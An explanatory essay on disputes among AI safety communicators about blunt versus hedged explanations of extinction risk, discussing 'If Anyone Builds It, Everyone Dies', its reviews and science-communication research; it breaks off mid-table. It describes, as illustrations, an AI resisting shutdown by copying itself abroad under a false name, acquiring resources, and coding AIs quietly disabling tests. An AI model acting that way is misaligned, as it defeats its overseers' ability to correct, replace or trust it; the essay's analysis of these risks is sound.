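# Vivid simplification or careful nuance: how AI safety communicators disagree about explaining the risk

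## What the dispute is about

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, writers, advocates and funders who work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. Most of them want the public to take the danger more seriously, but they disagree, sometimes sharply, about how to explain it. Some lead with a short, blunt claim or a memorable story. Others think this misstates the risk and will hurt the field later, so they include the probabilities and conditions.

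The basic argument starts from the fact that several companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Engineers train a modern AI, a very large network, on data and reward it for good results, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. This produces billions of numbers that they can interpret only in small part. Training may therefore leave the system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. Developers can often notice and correct this while the system is weaker than they are. A system much more capable than its developers could hide the mismatch, copy itself, acquire money and machines, and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. People could then lose control of their future, or die, even if the AI bore them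 no ill will. The most reasonable objection is that the argument has many steps, each of which might fail or take a century to happen. Defenders answer that it is hard to multiply the probabilities of these steps and get a risk small enough to ignore.

### Who does the explaining

Staff at AI companies have recently drawn very large audiences. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 150 million views when the L.A. Times column *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026) described the episode. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied within minutes that Coxon was right, and estimated the chance of human extinction within the next decade at above 10%.

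The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did mostly technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and then made warning the public its main work, as MIRI (2025) explained in an appeal to donors. Its communications team has since grown from 5 people to 13, according to MIRI's newsletter of March 2026. The team writes opinion pieces, appears in debates and on podcasts, and runs a daily news service, AI StopWatch. The service also covers jobs, privacy and robots, because MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to hear about extinction.

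Many people and organizations outside these two groups also present the risk to the public. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours have both turned parts of MIRI's case into videos. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that MIRI promoted but did not produce, sold around 80,000 cinema tickets in its first ten days, according to its makers. Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a show devoted entirely to the argument. For *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026), he debated a series of challengers in front of a live audience that voted on when to replace them. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, offers newcomers a textbook. Senator Bernie Sanders held a livestreamed forum on the subject in April 2026, and activists from the group Stop AI carry posters in San Francisco.

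### The book at the centre of the argument

Much of the dispute about style concerns one book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, published in September 2025. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. The title shortens the book's thesis, which is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they do not mean this as hyperbole.

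The book has three parts. The first explains why a superintelligence would be dangerous, largely by comparing AI training with human evolution. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI trained towards one result may end up with a goal that nobody planned or could have guessed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such goals would bring the AI into conflict with humanity, and that humanity would lose easily. The second part tells the story of one AI's takeover. The third proposes an international treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, monitoring of any cluster larger than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more powerful techniques, and enforcement that includes bombing data centres as a last resort.

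The book sold well for its genre. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post that refers to the book by its initials, records it at number 7 on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction. By mid-2026 the book was out in seven other languages. The ranks are weak evidence that the title won over strangers, because they compare a week's sales with those of other books, and MIRI itself says the book might never have made the list without the community's organised help. MIRI also reports that production and promotion cost far more than the book earned.

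Despite its blunt title, the book drew endorsers ranging from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to the political strategist Steve Bannon. They included former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post from before publication, records some surprise that so many scientists and academics would endorse it. MIRI describes journalists' reactions as often polarised, with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it.

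Readers who already worried about AI also disagreed about the book. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended it to general readers, though both were less certain of its main premise than its authors were. Clara Collier, who says she seriously worries about superintelligence, reviewed it for Asterisk magazine in *More Was Possible*. She judged it less coherent than the authors' old blog posts and said it left premises unexplained, including the sudden leap in capability on which she thinks the argument depends. A fellow rationalist soon published a rebuttal, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, agreeing with her that details matter but finding her review disappointing. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader had looked forward to a clear account of why experts are concerned and did not find one.

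Transformer's *Book Review* is harder to place. The reviewer, writing for an AI policy outlet, wanted a clarion call and thought one was badly needed. He found the core arguments intuitive and many of the analogies elegant. His larger complaint was the prose, which he called a chore and said lapsed into fantasy-novel flourishes that "do not project competence". He also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had described their policies in the most shocking way possible. A commenter replied that nobody can address everything in 233 pages and that the book's website gives far more detail. The reviewer conceded that the style might suit a general reader better than it suited him, and other critics had called the book extremely readable.

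### Two camps, two estimates

Alexander's review describes the division through an exchange he had with MIRI while advising on AI grants. He asked why anyone should fund MIRI rather than newer groups with better credentials and more famous spokespeople, and MIRI cited its moral clarity.

On his account, most people in AI safety are incrementalists. They think there is some chance, perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent, that AI turns against humanity, and they are unsure what to do about it. So they try to keep the companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay competitive, invest in research, and put themselves in a position to act when the threat is clearer. They believe that a moderate, cautious tone preserves their access to universities, industry and government. MIRI considers these measures hopelessly inadequate and wants a ban on research that makes AI more capable. It believes that the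 public is tired of carefully tested, noncommittal language and might rise against AI if someone made the case unambiguously.

Alexander is a party to the dispute. He calls himself a boring moderate, puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by a rival group of writers. But he accepts that both sides are honest and that neither wants to adjust its message for publicity. He also notes that each side happens to think its sincere view is better publicity too.

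That coincidence deserves some suspicion, since people easily believe that the candid thing to say is also the most effective. It also means that part of the disagreement about style is a disagreement about facts. Alexander guesses that MIRI puts the chance of extinction at around 95 to 99 percent. For someone who believes that, "everyone dies" is close to a plain report and adding "there is a chance that" would mislead, while someone who puts the chance at 15 percent would find "everyone dies" a gross exaggeration. An incrementalist who asks MIRI to soften its language is therefore asking it to say something it thinks is false, and MIRI asks the same of incrementalists when it demands that they speak without qualification.

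In 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares signed it too, but they thought it was a severe understatement, according to Business Standard's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Soares and Collier disagree about how much the difference in estimates matters to the public. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay of September 2026, Soares calls "at least a 10% chance of human extinction" a "slightly weaker version" of his own view. Numerically it is far weaker, but he seems to mean that a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying would already be reason enough to stop. Collier thinks the difference matters more. In her view, people who expect AI to improve gradually, with several competing systems and many chances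 to catch one misbehaving, have reason to do research on today's models, while people who expect a single sudden leap have reason to halt everything. A message that blurs these two positions makes it unclear what its audience is being asked to support.

Moderating tone can lead to moderating demands in another way. In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, which announces his popular book on AI, Garrison Lovely admits that he had looked for proposals that would not get him dismissed as naive, even though he had come to think that the only adequate answer was to stop. He concluded that he had been trying to look serious instead of being serious. This is one writer's account, but it describes a temptation for incrementalists that has no obvious counterpart at MIRI.

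### Three choices in one argument

Messages about AI risk can differ in at least three ways. They can be short or long. They can be vivid, with named actors and events that carry some emotional force, or abstract. They can also be confident or hedged, where hedging means stating how uncertain the speaker is. People on both sides tend to treat these as a single choice between being simple and forceful and being careful and dull. The table varies an invented claim about AI risk, with an invented probability, one feature at a time.

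| Version | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Short, abstract, confident | A misaligned superintelligence will prevent its developers from shutting it down. |
| Longer | A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. A misaligned superintelligence will therefore prevent its developers from shutting it down, and because it plans better than they do, it will succeed. |
| More vivid | When the engineers reach for the switch, the machine will already be running in another country. |
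| Hedged | There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a misaligned superintelligence would prevent its developers from shutting it down. |
| Long, vivid and hedged | On Monday the engineers announce that they will replace the AI that runs their power grid. On Tuesday it rents servers abroad under a false name and copies itself onto them. On Friday they flip the switch, and the copy carries on. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that a misaligned superintelligence would do something of this kind. |

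The last version, a story with a probability attached, doesn't fit on a single scale from vivid to nuanced. Neither does the second, which spells out its reasoning but admits no doubt. In practice, the three choices do affect one another; for example, a hedge takes up words, and a poster has room for very few.

A hedge also differs from a caveat, which limits when a claim applies. The book's thesis has a caveat, the phrase about current techniques, but no hedge. In his 2026 essay, Soares kept the caveat and added a mild hedge by calling extinction "the most likely outcome".

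Real messages are scattered across these possibilities. Wennerberg (2026), writing as an outsider who takes no position on whether the predictions are true, collects several in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Stop AI's poster, "AI WILL KILL US ALL", is short and certain and tells no story. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote a lengthy post giving "maybe 20%" to the possibility that within a year misalignment would stop people from living normally because they were dead or enslaved or a war had started. Wennerberg complains that Shlegeris buried the threat in "dry qualifiers". Hubinger's reply to Coxon was short even though it hedged with a number, but to Wennerberg it read like a fun little factoid rather than a warning. Further towards the careful end, *I wrote a book on AI safety for general readers* announces twenty-one chapters that open with historical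 cases and claim no certainty, reporting estimates from below 1% among economists to 10–50% among safety researchers at leading AI companies.

The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also objected to different things. Collier objects to what they left out and how sure they sound despite the omissions. The Transformer reviewer shared some of those objections but was bothered most by their manner, so an author could satisfy either critic without satisfying the other.

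### Two fears

People who distrust blunt explanations of AI risk often worry that someone who first meets the case in a crude form, and notices its flaws, may later dismiss a better version without considering it. Psychologists describe a similar effect, called inoculation, in which people who have met a weakened and refuted form of an argument become more resistant to later persuasion.

The other concerns the field's standing. Claims that sound absurd, or that events seem to contradict, could embarrass everyone who works on the problem, including researchers who never made them, and deny incrementalists the access they are trying to keep. Wennerberg gives a small example of the reception they dread. He attended a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called the apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype AI companies' products. When Wennerberg asked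 why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, the audience laughed.

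## When a simplification becomes a distortion

Every explanation of the risk from AI leaves something out, including the careful ones, so a blunt message doesn't misstate the risk just because it omits a detail. A simplification becomes a distortion only when learning the missing detail would change what the audience believes or would do.

In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that many of the models scientists know to be false contribute to understanding, rather than serving as placeholders until someone finds the truth. She calls them "felicitous falsehoods", which depart from the facts in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand and bring out some feature that a complete description would obscure. On this view, judging a simplification requires knowing its purpose, since a model that is true enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

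Physics students, for example, learn a gas law that ignores the room that molecules take up and the attraction between them. The law is accurate enough for a driver who wonders why the tyres read high after a long run. If the air in a tyre warms from 10°C to 40°C, the law predicts that its absolute pressure will rise by about 11%, and the error is too small for a garage gauge to show. But the law would mislead someone designing a propane cylinder. It predicts that propane stays a gas at any pressure, whereas real propane at room temperature turns to liquid at around eight atmospheres because its molecules attract one another.

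Health reporting offers a more harmful example. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, imagine a study that finds a correlation between stress and drinking wine, which a newspaper then reports as wine causing stress. The newspaper's version is only slightly simpler, but it may be wrong, because stress may lead people to drink, or long working hours may cause both. A reader who gives up wine to feel calmer may find that it doesn't help.

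Whether a simplification distorts depends on the audience as well as the message. Specialists may mentally add the usual limits to an unqualified conclusion, but lay readers seem less inclined to. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, most of whom had university degrees, took scientific conclusions to be more general and more credible than experts did.

The test is harder to apply when people disagree about what the full account is. A speaker can sincerely think a step is obvious and still distort the argument by leaving it out. So it seems better to judge the omission by whether an informed reader could reasonably reject the missing step, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

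### From a qualified claim to an unqualified one

Buck Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, applies something like this standard to their book in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is quite sympathetic to the claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, everyone dies. But he objects that Yudkowsky and Soares often state or imply the title's version, which leaves out the condition about techniques, as though the two claims were interchangeable. He reconstructs two arguments that would lead from the first claim to the second.

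| | If the world has not changed | If the changes do not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting claim | If anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die. | The same. |
| Complication | None. | The world may look very different by then. Decades may have passed, fairly powerful AI may have been around for a while, and researchers may have much more experience of controlling it. |
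| Premise that the argument needs | Superintelligence will in fact arrive in a world very similar to today's. | These differences will not affect the outcome. |
| Conclusion | Everyone will die. | Everyone will die. |

Both conclusions assume that somebody will build a superintelligence, which the title leaves open. Let S mean that someone builds a superintelligence, T that it happens in conditions like today's, and D that everyone dies. The qualified claim is "if S and T, then D", and the title is "if S, then D". To get from the qualified claim to the title, Yudkowsky and Soares must argue either that nobody will build a superintelligence in other conditions, as in the left-hand column, or that everyone dies in those conditions too, as in the right-hand one.

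Someone might defend the left-hand premise by arguing that superintelligence will come very soon, or that weaker AIs will have little effect on the world before it arrives. Shlegeris made this argument about five years earlier, before he began to change his mind about how quickly AI would improve. He doesn't think Yudkowsky and Soares can be relying on it, because they claim not to know when superintelligence will come and don't argue that weaker AIs will be unimportant. That leaves the premise that the changes won't help. He says they are confident of this, but that the book contains almost nothing about it.

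Shlegeris rejects the premise. He pictures superintelligence arriving after researchers have worked with AIs far more capable than today's and grown used to seeing them do unintended things with noticeably bad results. He thinks this period will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader accepts the qualified claim almost completely, and puts the chance of extinction at 95% if superintelligence arrives in conditions like today's. The reader thinks such conditions are 40% likely, and puts the chance of extinction at 30% otherwise. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 56%, which is terrifying but far from the certainty implied by "everyone dies".

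Some people who commented on the review defended the left-hand premise. One argued that if nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence as soon as they can, the world won't have had time to change enough to rescue anyone. This is a serious reply, and its strength depends on how long the intermediate period lasts. Readers of the book needed to see this kind of argument to judge the title.

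Another commenter defended leaving the intermediate period out of the book. This person gave perhaps a 5–15% chance that slightly superhuman AIs would help people agree to hold off building anything stronger, but thought it would be a terrible plan to count on and that readers would wonder why the book mentioned it. Someone else then drafted a passage describing the period as an important and unpredictable part of the situation. It was under 200 words, and would have made the book at most about a third of one percent longer. Although the two disagreed about the period's effect, the defender agreed that a section like this would be good, except for a sentence saying that the uncertainty makes extinction less likely, since weaker AIs might also create so much economic momentum that nobody could stop in time.

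### Why Shlegeris recommends the book anyway

Shlegeris still wants lay readers to read the book. He thinks its first two parts are the best available explanation of misalignment for a general audience, though he might tell people to skip the third because he considers its proposals poor. He expects some readers to believe the parts he thinks are wrong, which he calls slightly bad but better than never engaging with a serious argument about the risk. He also found it hard to imagine anyone writing a much better book. When Darren McKee asked whether he had read *Uncontrollable*, McKee's own earlier introduction for general readers, Shlegeris admitted that he hadn't. According to the round-up *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found the book's central claims overconfident but still called it "a much-needed missing piece".

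A reviewer can consistently call a book distorted and recommend it. Whether it is distorted depends on how a reader's conclusion compares with what the full account supports, while whether to recommend it depends on what the reader would otherwise have thought. But even by the second standard, a distorted book can leave a reader further from what the evidence supports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evidence supports a 35% chance of catastrophe and the book moves a reader from 1% to 95%. The reader's estimate goes from 34 points too low to 60 points too high. Shlegeris's recommendation makes more sense as a bet on what readers will do next. Someone at 1% ignores the subject, whereas someone at 95% wants AI companies to be careful and may read something else about it.

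In a comment added after the review, Shlegeris wrote that he had come to see the book's mistaken thesis as a bigger problem. He found it annoying that he and people like him had to add, when recommending the book, that it was overblown and skipped important steps.

### Does the speed of progress matter?

Collier is less forgiving, because she thinks the right policy depends on how a takeover would happen. In her view, the book's proposal to monitor AI chips rests on specific beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence that other systems can't monitor or counter. She says Yudkowsky and Soares discuss these beliefs too briefly but spend whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want.

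Collier is bothered most by how little Yudkowsky and Soares say about fast takeoff, a sudden leap in AI capability. She found two sentences about it in the introduction and no defence of it. Yet they also write that humanity gets only one shot at making a superintelligence safe, so engineers won't be able to learn from their mistakes. Collier thinks this follows only if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that nobody can learn much from them. If AI improves continuously, even quickly, people will have weaker systems to practise on.

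Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of Collier's review that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. In a LessWrong discussion of the review, Garrett Baker quoted a similar statement from the book's online supplement. The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, however long that takes.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gave the institute's fullest answer in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said that Yudkowsky and Soares had deliberately written their takeover story around an AI that can't improve itself much until it has already won. He also said that having only one shot doesn't mean earlier experience is useless. If astronomers discovered an asteroid late, engineers might know a great deal about spacecraft and still have only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. Similarly,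 a weak AI that tried to take over the world and failed would teach researchers something, but it wouldn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Harms thinks today's safety research is relevant and wants more of it, but he doubts it will be enough.

Collier conceded part of this in her reply. She had considered several terms and chosen the most extreme, "intelligence explosion", which she now agreed was inaccurate. But she still thought the book's case required a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She also thought Harms had assumed his conclusion by defining a superintelligence as capable of taking over the world, when some superintelligences might not be. The biologists she had asked doubted that an AI could carry out the bioengineering in MIRI's scenarios without many slow laboratory experiments. So there might be a long period in which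 AIs outperform human experts but still can't overthrow humanity, and much would depend on how people responded during it. She said she would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

### Which omissions fail the test

Leaving out fast takeoff is mostly an acceptable simplification. Harms seems right that an AI could become dangerous after decades of steady progress, so a reader who learned of the controversy would still have reason to worry. Learning of it would affect the reader's confidence, but mainly because, as Shlegeris argues, slow progress leaves more time for the world to change. Collier said his review helped her express her own point.

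Collier's complaint about Sydney is weaker. Sydney was a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile to a journalist in 2023, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example of AIs developing in strange ways. She objects that they don't mention how rare such outbursts have become now that developers know how to prevent most of them. Harms denies that developers have solved the underlying problem, citing chatbots that drive users into delusions and coding AIs that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. Collier herself agrees that methods that worked on a small model from 2023 may fail on a much more capable one, so knowing about the improvement would reassure readers about chatbots without much changing their view of superintelligence.

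The missing condition in the title misleads people who see only the cover. They could easily conclude that nobody will ever be able to build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to believe that, as one of Shlegeris's commenters pointed out. The misunderstanding probably has little effect on what those people would support this decade, since they would want a halt either way.

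Leaving unstated the premise that changes in the world won't help is a clear failure. Many informed people reject that premise, and anyone who does can't be nearly certain of extinction. *The title is reasonable*, a post defending Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that they are sincere, which answers any charge of dishonesty. But a reader who has never heard of the premise can't decide whether to share their confidence in it. One of Shlegeris's commenters compared his objections with those of the philosopher Will MacAskill and the journalist Kelsey Piper, and found no specific point that all three had made. The closest was that the book is not explicit or convincing enough about making AIs safe step by step as they improve. Shlegeris replied that he had discussed the book with both, and that they largely agreed but had emphasised different things.

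The best defence of the omission is that including the missing premise wouldn't change what people do. Vaniver, a LessWrong user, argued in a comment on Collier's review that ordinary people who believed what the optimists believe would probably still want to shut everything down. He compared them to outsiders who overhear virologists calmly discussing whether to make diseases deadlier, and ask if they are insane. He may well be right about people who have never considered the question, but his argument is less helpful to someone choosing between a worldwide ban and the incremental measures that Shlegeris prefers, because that choice depends largely on whether the intermediate period will offer chances to reduce the risk. According to Wildeford's summary, which Harms quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares also ask people who aren't fully convinced to support a smaller step, preparing the means to halt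 AI development later. The missing premise hardly matters to that request, since it makes sense at 56% as well as at 95%.

### Where exaggeration enters

Scientists often blame journalists for distorting their work. To check this, Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or drew a stronger conclusion about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine can increase cancer risk".

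| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Unsupported conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, which the scientists had usually approved. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because some papers may lead everyone who writes about them to exaggerate. It also uses the published paper as the standard, and papers may themselves be overcautious or overstated. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so they probably copied many of the exaggerated claims.

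Exaggeration doesn't seem to have attracted much more news coverage. For causal claims, 57% of the exaggerated releases led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and the gaps for the other two kinds were just as small. Chance could explain all of these differences, though the samples were too small to rule out a useful advantage. The exaggerated releases might also have described duller research, in which case exaggeration might have helped them get about as much coverage as the others.

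An experiment can deal with that problem. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues persuaded nine British press offices to send them health-related press releases before publication, and randomly assigned 312 releases to one of four treatments. For some, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation and "increases" for an experiment. For others, they suggested a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases received both suggestions, and the rest received only a trivial change of wording. The offices could refuse any suggestion. The researchers then coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which treatment each release had received.

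The randomized comparison showed very little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording and 52% when they hadn't. The main claims in the text barely differed, and the increase in stories that explained cause and effect, from 10% to 15%, could have been chance. This was partly because press offices had already grown more careful before the researchers suggested any changes, so releases were similar across the groups. When the researchers instead compared releases by their content, the differences were much larger. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories if the release's headline did, and in 32% if it didn't. This second comparison wasn't random, so it has some of the weaknesses of the 2014 study.

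Accuracy did not detectably reduce coverage, as 55% of the releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. Releases that ended up with an explanation of cause and effect made the news more often than those without one (66% against 52%), but press officers may have been more willing to add one when they already expected a story to do well.

Where writers on AI put a qualification may affect whether it reaches the public. In health coverage, when a press release included a separate sentence about cause and effect, only 20% of news stories included one, but careful wording in the release's headline or main claim usually carried over. Yudkowsky and Soares's book states its condition about current techniques in the text but not in the title. If AI coverage works like health coverage, which nobody has shown, many people will hear the book's thesis without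 that condition.

### What easy reading does to readers

An explanation can also mislead readers because it is easy to understand. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues asked 73 German adults to help an imaginary friend with health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. The participants read a real article on each question, two from popular outlets such as the tabloid *Bild* and two from publications for experts. They found both kinds credible, but agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, felt surer of their own judgement after reading them, and were less inclined to consult an expert.

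Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* pointed out that the sample was small. Tabloid articles also differ from specialist ones in more than difficulty. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims About Which They Hold Prior Beliefs*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) describe an earlier experiment that avoided this second problem. Participants read arguments about medical questions that differed only in whether they used technical terms or everyday words. Again, the easier version made people agree more, trust themselves more and feel less need for an expert. Apparently they took the text's simplicity as a sign that the subject was simple.

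Even an accurate explanation can therefore distort, by the test at the start of this section, if it hides how difficult the subject is and readers stop looking for help. The harm depends on the claim. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) notes that more confident readers may make better decisions if the information is valid and the simplification accurate. Such confidence is riskier when the subject is AI, because experts disagree so widely that a reader who consults only one easy source may never discover the range of opinion.

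The effect also occurs outside print. Salzmann and colleagues showed 179 people animated summaries of scientific studies, in either plain or academic language. Viewers found the plain versions more credible and felt better able to evaluate the research. This is some reason for concern, because much of the case about AI now reaches the public through videos. However, other experiments have found that people sometimes trust a text more when it looks scientific.

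Prior beliefs seem to limit the effect. A 2021 study by Scharrer and colleagues tested 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Easy texts made them more confident only when the claim agreed with what they already thought. If the same is true of AI, an easy-to-read account of extinction would do little to persuade people who find the idea ridiculous and would mostly make people who already believe it more confident.

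Telling readers that a topic is complex or disputed reduced the effect in earlier experiments but did not remove it. Salzmann and colleagues showed half of their participants a video about the bias, and it made no difference. Shlegeris recommends the book while warning that it skips important steps, which is probably better than recommending it without comment. But someone who has just read a clear and persuasive book may not feel that any steps are missing.

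## Reaching many people or keeping the idea intact

An accurate explanation helps little if hardly anyone hears it, and the channels that reach the most people tend to leave the least room for qualifications. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, were arguing about this trade-off ten years ago. Much of the movement's money and attention has since shifted to AI safety, so their arguments also apply to explaining AI risk.

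### The fidelity model

In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the nonprofit Centre for Effective Altruism, proposed judging communication channels by their fidelity, meaning how much of an idea's content and qualifications survives when people pass it on. He began with the telephone game, in which a message gets distorted as children whisper it down a line. If they wrote the message down instead, most of it would survive, apart from a few mistakes caused by bad handwriting, and if they forwarded it by email, all of it would.

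Vaughan thought complex ideas face a slightly different problem. Readers of a short article get exactly what the journalist wrote, but the article has no room for the considerations that made the idea sensible, so they come away with a similar idea that differs in important ways. He suggested judging a channel by four components. Breadth is how many ideas a speaker can cover, and depth is how much nuance the speaker can add. Environment is whether the audience is in a setting where people change their minds. Feedback is whether the speaker can adjust the message over time to make it more accurate. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation in person does well on all four.

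His main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whether this does more good than working for a charity depends partly on who would otherwise take the job, what the person is unusually good at, and what skills the job would teach. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote a 15-page academic paper on the subject. When he and others presented a simple version to the mass media, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan accepted that such articles probably reached many orders of magnitude more people than the paper, and that MacAskill had hoped this would be worth some distortion. But effective altruists then heard outsiders describe the whole movement as a scheme for making as much money as possible and giving it away.

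The Centre for Effective Altruism responded by moving away from mass media and towards books, podcasts, conferences, local groups and academic work. In its summary of the model in *Models of Community Building*, it also draws a milder lesson, to think about how to retain nuance on any platform.

The model is harder to apply to a work that reaches people in several forms. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published through a good channel by the Centre's standard, since it is a whole book with a long online supplement. But many more people have probably seen its unconditional title than have read it. The trial with British press offices also suggested that writers have some control over which parts of a message survive. Vaughan doubted that clever framing could preserve an idea on its own, and though he may be right, it seems to help.

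### How publicity can shrink a movement

A garbled version does more harm if the people who hear it are hard to win over later, and *How valuable is movement growth?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to worry that they are. Cotton-Barratt described people by their awareness, or how much they know about a movement, and their inclination, or how favourably they feel towards it or would feel if they knew more. People who are informed and favourable do the movement's work and recruit others, while those who are informed and hostile oppose it and may put other people off. He used "publicity" for work that raises awareness among many people, and "advocacy" for work that reaches fewer but improves their opinion.

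Which of these is better depends on how the movement will end. If almost everyone will eventually agree, as happened with removing lead from consumer products, publicity makes that happen sooner. The same is true if the cause needs only a fixed amount of work. But many large movements end in lasting controversy, as with abortion, where nearly everyone knows the issue and opinion stays divided. In those cases, the number of eventual supporters depends on what people come to think of the movement, and publicity that annoys them can reduce that number.

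Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that gains 10 a day and will eventually reach one million. Some controversial publicity would bring in 300 people now but put off 1% of those who would otherwise have been interested. This looks worthwhile at the movement's present size, when 1% is only 100 people, but at its full size the loss would be 10,000.

His method also gives the total work gained and lost. The 300 recruits put the movement 30 days ahead of schedule. Staying 30 days ahead while it grows by a further 990,000 people yields 30 × 990,000 extra days of work, or about 81,000 person-years. Once growth stops, having 10,000 fewer supporters means losing 10,000 person-years of work every year. The loss therefore exceeds the gain after about eight years and is more than twice as large after twenty.

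Small changes in opinion can greatly change the size of a movement because most people never join one. Suppose that opinions in a population of a billion follow a bell curve, and that only people at least 3.8 standard deviations more favourable than average take part, which gives 72,000 supporters. If the movement became just appealing enough to attract people at 3.7 standard deviations, it would gain another 35,000. If it became less appealing by the same amount, it would lose a large share of its supporters.

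These figures are illustrations, and Cotton-Barratt says his estimates for the real movement are guesses. How far the example applies to AI depends partly on how much time is left, because he makes an exception for causes where early work is much more valuable than later work. Someone who agrees with Coxon that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade has little reason to care about the size of the movement in 2050 and might sensibly take the 300 recruits, but someone who expects the argument to last for decades probably shouldn't.

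But Cotton-Barratt also thought that movements should be especially careful not to make enemies when they need political agreement, because a small group that nobody opposes may influence policy more than a large one with vocal opponents. MIRI believes that time is short and wants an international treaty, so under his model it has reasons for both publicity and caution.

He also assumed that a movement's own members cause most of its growth. This seems doubtful for AI, because people also learn about it by using it and reading the news. If most people join because of outside events, 300 early supporters will speed up the movement's growth much less, but a lasting change in how people regard the movement could still matter.

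In a foreword added in 2017, Cotton-Barratt wrote that larger movements are harder to coordinate, and that some causes might do best with a fairly small number of well-placed people. That could be true of technical research on AI, but a campaign for a worldwide ban presumably needs more support. The Centre for Effective Altruism found it hard to change people's inclination, and settled on informing those already well disposed. That policy suits an organization looking for recruits much better than one trying to change public opinion.

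### When a larger audience is worth the errors

An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between reaching many people and keeping the idea intact. A short video reaches a million people, most of whom take away nothing, while a long talk reaches 10,000.

| | Video | Talk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Take away the right idea | 5%, or 50,000 | 60%, or 6,000 |
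| Take away a wrong idea | 20%, or 200,000 | 5%, or 500 |

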